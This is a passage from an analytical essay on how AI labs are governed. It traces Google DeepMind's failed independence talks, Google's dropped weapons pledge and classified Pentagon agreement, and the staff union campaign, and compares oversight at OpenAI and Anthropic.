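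Olson's date for the formal end is more reliable. She was writing only weeks later, and many people witness an announcement to staff, few of whom would misremember its date by two years. Suleyman was recalling the talks four years later, when he ran a rival company, and he was not at DeepMind for the last part of them because he went on leave in August 2019 and then moved to a policy job at Google. His departure probably hurt the founders' chances. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, and if the Journal is right, the talks continued for another 20 months without him.

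Mallaby had the best access of the three, and according to the post, most of his book is carefully researched. But he did his interviews long after the events, and both founders had positions to protect. Suleyman now runs an AI division at Microsoft. Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive when the book came out, and became chairman only in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He had to keep working with the executives who had refused him, which gave him a reason to play down how hostile the talks had been.

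The two dates may refer to different events. Google could have lost interest in 2019 but let the talks continue until it was ready to end them in 2021. In that case, DeepMind's staff worked for up to two years under leaders who were still officially seeking independence after Google had decided against it.

Olson also reported that a board made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead. Those executives could outvote everyone else on the board, whereas Alphabet would have needed at least two outside votes to win a dispute on the 3-3-3 board.

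## What Google's later conduct and other oversight bodies show

The failed talks left Suleyman wanting regulation. Hassabis told Mallaby he had instead concluded that boards and charters would fail in a crisis, so safety depended on trust and having a say in decisions.

Later events can test this claim. If influence inside Google protects the public, the company should have kept its AI commitments as Hassabis's position grew stronger. The test is rough, because private influence leaves few traces. If Hassabis privately talked Pichai out of a dangerous project, nobody outside the company would know the project had existed.

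### The weapons pledge

Hassabis's position did grow stronger. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and reported directly to Pichai, according to 21CTO's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. Two years after refusing DeepMind independence, Google had put him in charge of all its main AI research. In one respect this was more than he had asked for, since the 3-3-3 board would have governed only DeepMind. But the merger also made the bid for independence much harder to revive, because DeepMind's researchers now built Gemini, the models behind Google's own products.

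The clearest early test came in February 2025 and concerned weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone operations. Google abandoned the contract and published AI principles that included a list of applications it would not pursue. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned over Google's later agreement with the Pentagon, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the list ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The list was already weaker than the promise Google made when it bought DeepMind.

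Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. The post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). His co-authorship shows that he publicly supported the decision, but not who proposed it or whether he had argued for keeping any of the old wording.

Turner quotes a later interview in which Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. Hassabis added that "Nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

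Hassabis was partly right, because the 2018 principles did include a test that weighed benefits against harms. But they also ruled out some uses regardless of the benefits, and Google removed those exclusions. Outsiders could compare the list of forbidden uses with Google's contracts, but they can check how Google weighs benefits against harms only if Google shows them.

### The Pentagon agreement

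Google's military work then expanded in stages. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched a platform for its staff that ran on Gemini, and in March 2026, Google supplied AI agents for use on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web. On April 27, 2026, Google signed an agreement that extended this access to classified work. A spokesperson confirmed the company had amended its Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

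The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" (Android Authority, *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026). According to press reports that Turner quotes, both sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words" (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Fortune, 2026).

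Based on the reported wording, the critics have the stronger argument. The restrictions state what the parties expect, and Google apparently cannot enforce them. It might not even learn of a breach on a classified network. But the full contract is secret and could contain protections that nobody has leaked.

Google openly defended the agreement. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff that working with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that Google could also point to other companies that had accepted the same language, and to the legal and business risks of refusing. After Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance,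 the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

Hassabis's part in the decision is mostly unknown. On April 1, Turner sent him a 25-page proposal for overseeing military contracts. It would have forbidden Google to supply AI for attacks without human control over each one, or for profiling people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees would have advised on contracts. Google could have overruled the body, but would have had to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report, and could not have dissolved the body without advance notice. Turner designed these rules to stop Google from quietly weakening the body, as he thought it had weakened its principles.

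By Turner's account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal, and they had not done so by the time Google signed the Pentagon agreement. Turner warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. His account shows that Hassabis received a specific plan and passed it on, but not whether he supported the agreement, opposed it or had any real say. The proposal also relied on one person, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to appoint the reviewers, and he left the company about four months later.

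Some evidence suggests that Google could still restrain itself without the public pledge. On February 11, 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg found, in a report Turner quotes, that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner accepts that this review had real force. But the reviewers knew what the contest was for, whereas under an agreement that covers any lawful purpose, Google may never know which uses to review.

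According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, by July 2026 Hassabis was proposing a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. This is consistent with what he told Mallaby, since a company can't abolish a government body as it can its own ethics board. But it suggests that he no longer thought, if he ever had, that trust between executives would be enough.

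### From chief executive to chair

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up running the laboratory and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini and frontier research. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, not a chief executive. In the staff memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to focus on "the big picture", and Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role.

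Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees saw the lesser title as a sign of the unit's shrinking influence.

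The move matters here mainly for its effect on Hassabis's argument. He still has a seat at the table, but his new job is to advise the people who run the laboratory. If safety depends on who holds that seat, it has to be rebuilt whenever that person changes jobs. Hassabis wrote that his successor, Kavukcuoglu, had championed DeepMind's mission "from day one", and Kavukcuoglu may share all of Hassabis's views, but outsiders have no document that would hold him to them. The health reviewers warned of the same problem in 2018.

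### The staff's own demand for oversight

In May 2026, a few days after news of the Pentagon agreement broke, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge and stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also asked for an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds and for an independent ethics oversight body. DeepMind's founders had demanded such a body from Google twelve years earlier, and one of them, Hassabis, was now part of the management that employees were petitioning. One researcher told Nolan that staff hoped for "a seat at the table", a metaphor Hassabis had also used, perhaps in ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board.

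The vote behind the request was narrower than Nolan's headline implies. The CWU polled only its own members at DeepMind, and 98% backed the bid. The company replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements were accurate, because union members had voted to ask for recognition but the London workforce as a whole had not voted. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters, so the result is little evidence of opinion across the office.

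Google rejected voluntary recognition on May 19 but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks produced no agreement, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides disputes over recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the unions want the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as "box-ticking", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith.

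As of December 1, the ballot still had no public date. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of employees the unions would represent at 1,200, while WIRED puts it at about 1,000. The two sides had already clashed over which staff to include.

A ballot under this procedure differs from a management promise because Google could not cancel it or ignore the result. The committee can order a vote over the company's objections. If the unions win, Google must negotiate with them. If they cannot agree on how to negotiate, the committee can impose a method that the courts will enforce. Google could not normally apply to end the arrangement for three years, far longer than DeepMind Health's 12 principles lasted.

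But the law would force Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, which is much less than the employees want. In May, a Google DeepMind spokesperson used almost the same words to describe what the company had declined to bargain over, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn's sources say management now argues that staff cannot bargain over which projects they work on. Management appears to be right about the compulsory part of the process. Google could choose to discuss military contracts or an ethics body, but it would not have to agree to anything in either case, so the employees' influence would still depend on how badly Google wanted to keep them.

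The unions could also lose, as the CWU did at an Apple shop in Cambridge. It applied to represent staff there in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee ruled that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

The campaign has probably already affected what outsiders can learn about DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union before resigning over DeepMind's military work, published her employment contract, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses. DeepMind's researchers knew far more than the health reviewers but may have been much less free to criticise the company.

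### Other companies' attempts

Google's 2019 advisory council, OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's 2026 arrangement with outside evaluators offer only a limited comparison with DeepMind's experience, because they had different jobs and powers. The two older ones are famous because they failed. A board that quietly did its work for ten years would be less likely to attract attention, so these few cases can show how an oversight body can fail, but not how often that happens.

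The council, whose collapse Suleyman blamed for the failure of the talks, was the weakest of the oversight bodies. Google named its eight members on March 26, 2019, and disbanded it on April 4, before it had held a meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against Kay Coles James's appointment. Google could end the council at any time. The council also could not block anything, so its fate is weak evidence of how a body with real power would cope with a crisis.

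A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to no shareholders, much as the directors of DeepMind's proposed global interest company would have done. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Nobody had the legal right to remove the directors, but they could not run the company without staff or money.

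OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for Hassabis's view that boards fail in a crisis. The same kind of staff loyalty that had given DeepMind's founders leverage over Google defeated OpenAI's independent board. An independent DeepMind could have had the same problem if its directors had tried to overrule Hassabis. But OpenAI's experience does not support his other claim, that trust is a better safeguard. The directors said they acted because they could no longer trust Altman, and a company without a board that can step in has even less protection when trust fails.

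Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders less power but more information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. As Anthropic describes the terms, METR can examine its work and publish findings but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model.

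METR's position is similar to that of the Independent Review Panel, but with a large difference in scope, since METR can examine Anthropic's AI and the panel could review only DeepMind's health unit. The comparison with bank examiners overstates how secure METR's access is. The law prevents a bank from sending its examiners away, but no law required Anthropic to admit METR, so Anthropic could presumably end the access. Doing so would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. The arrangement is less than two months old and won't be properly tested until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic badly wants to keep private.
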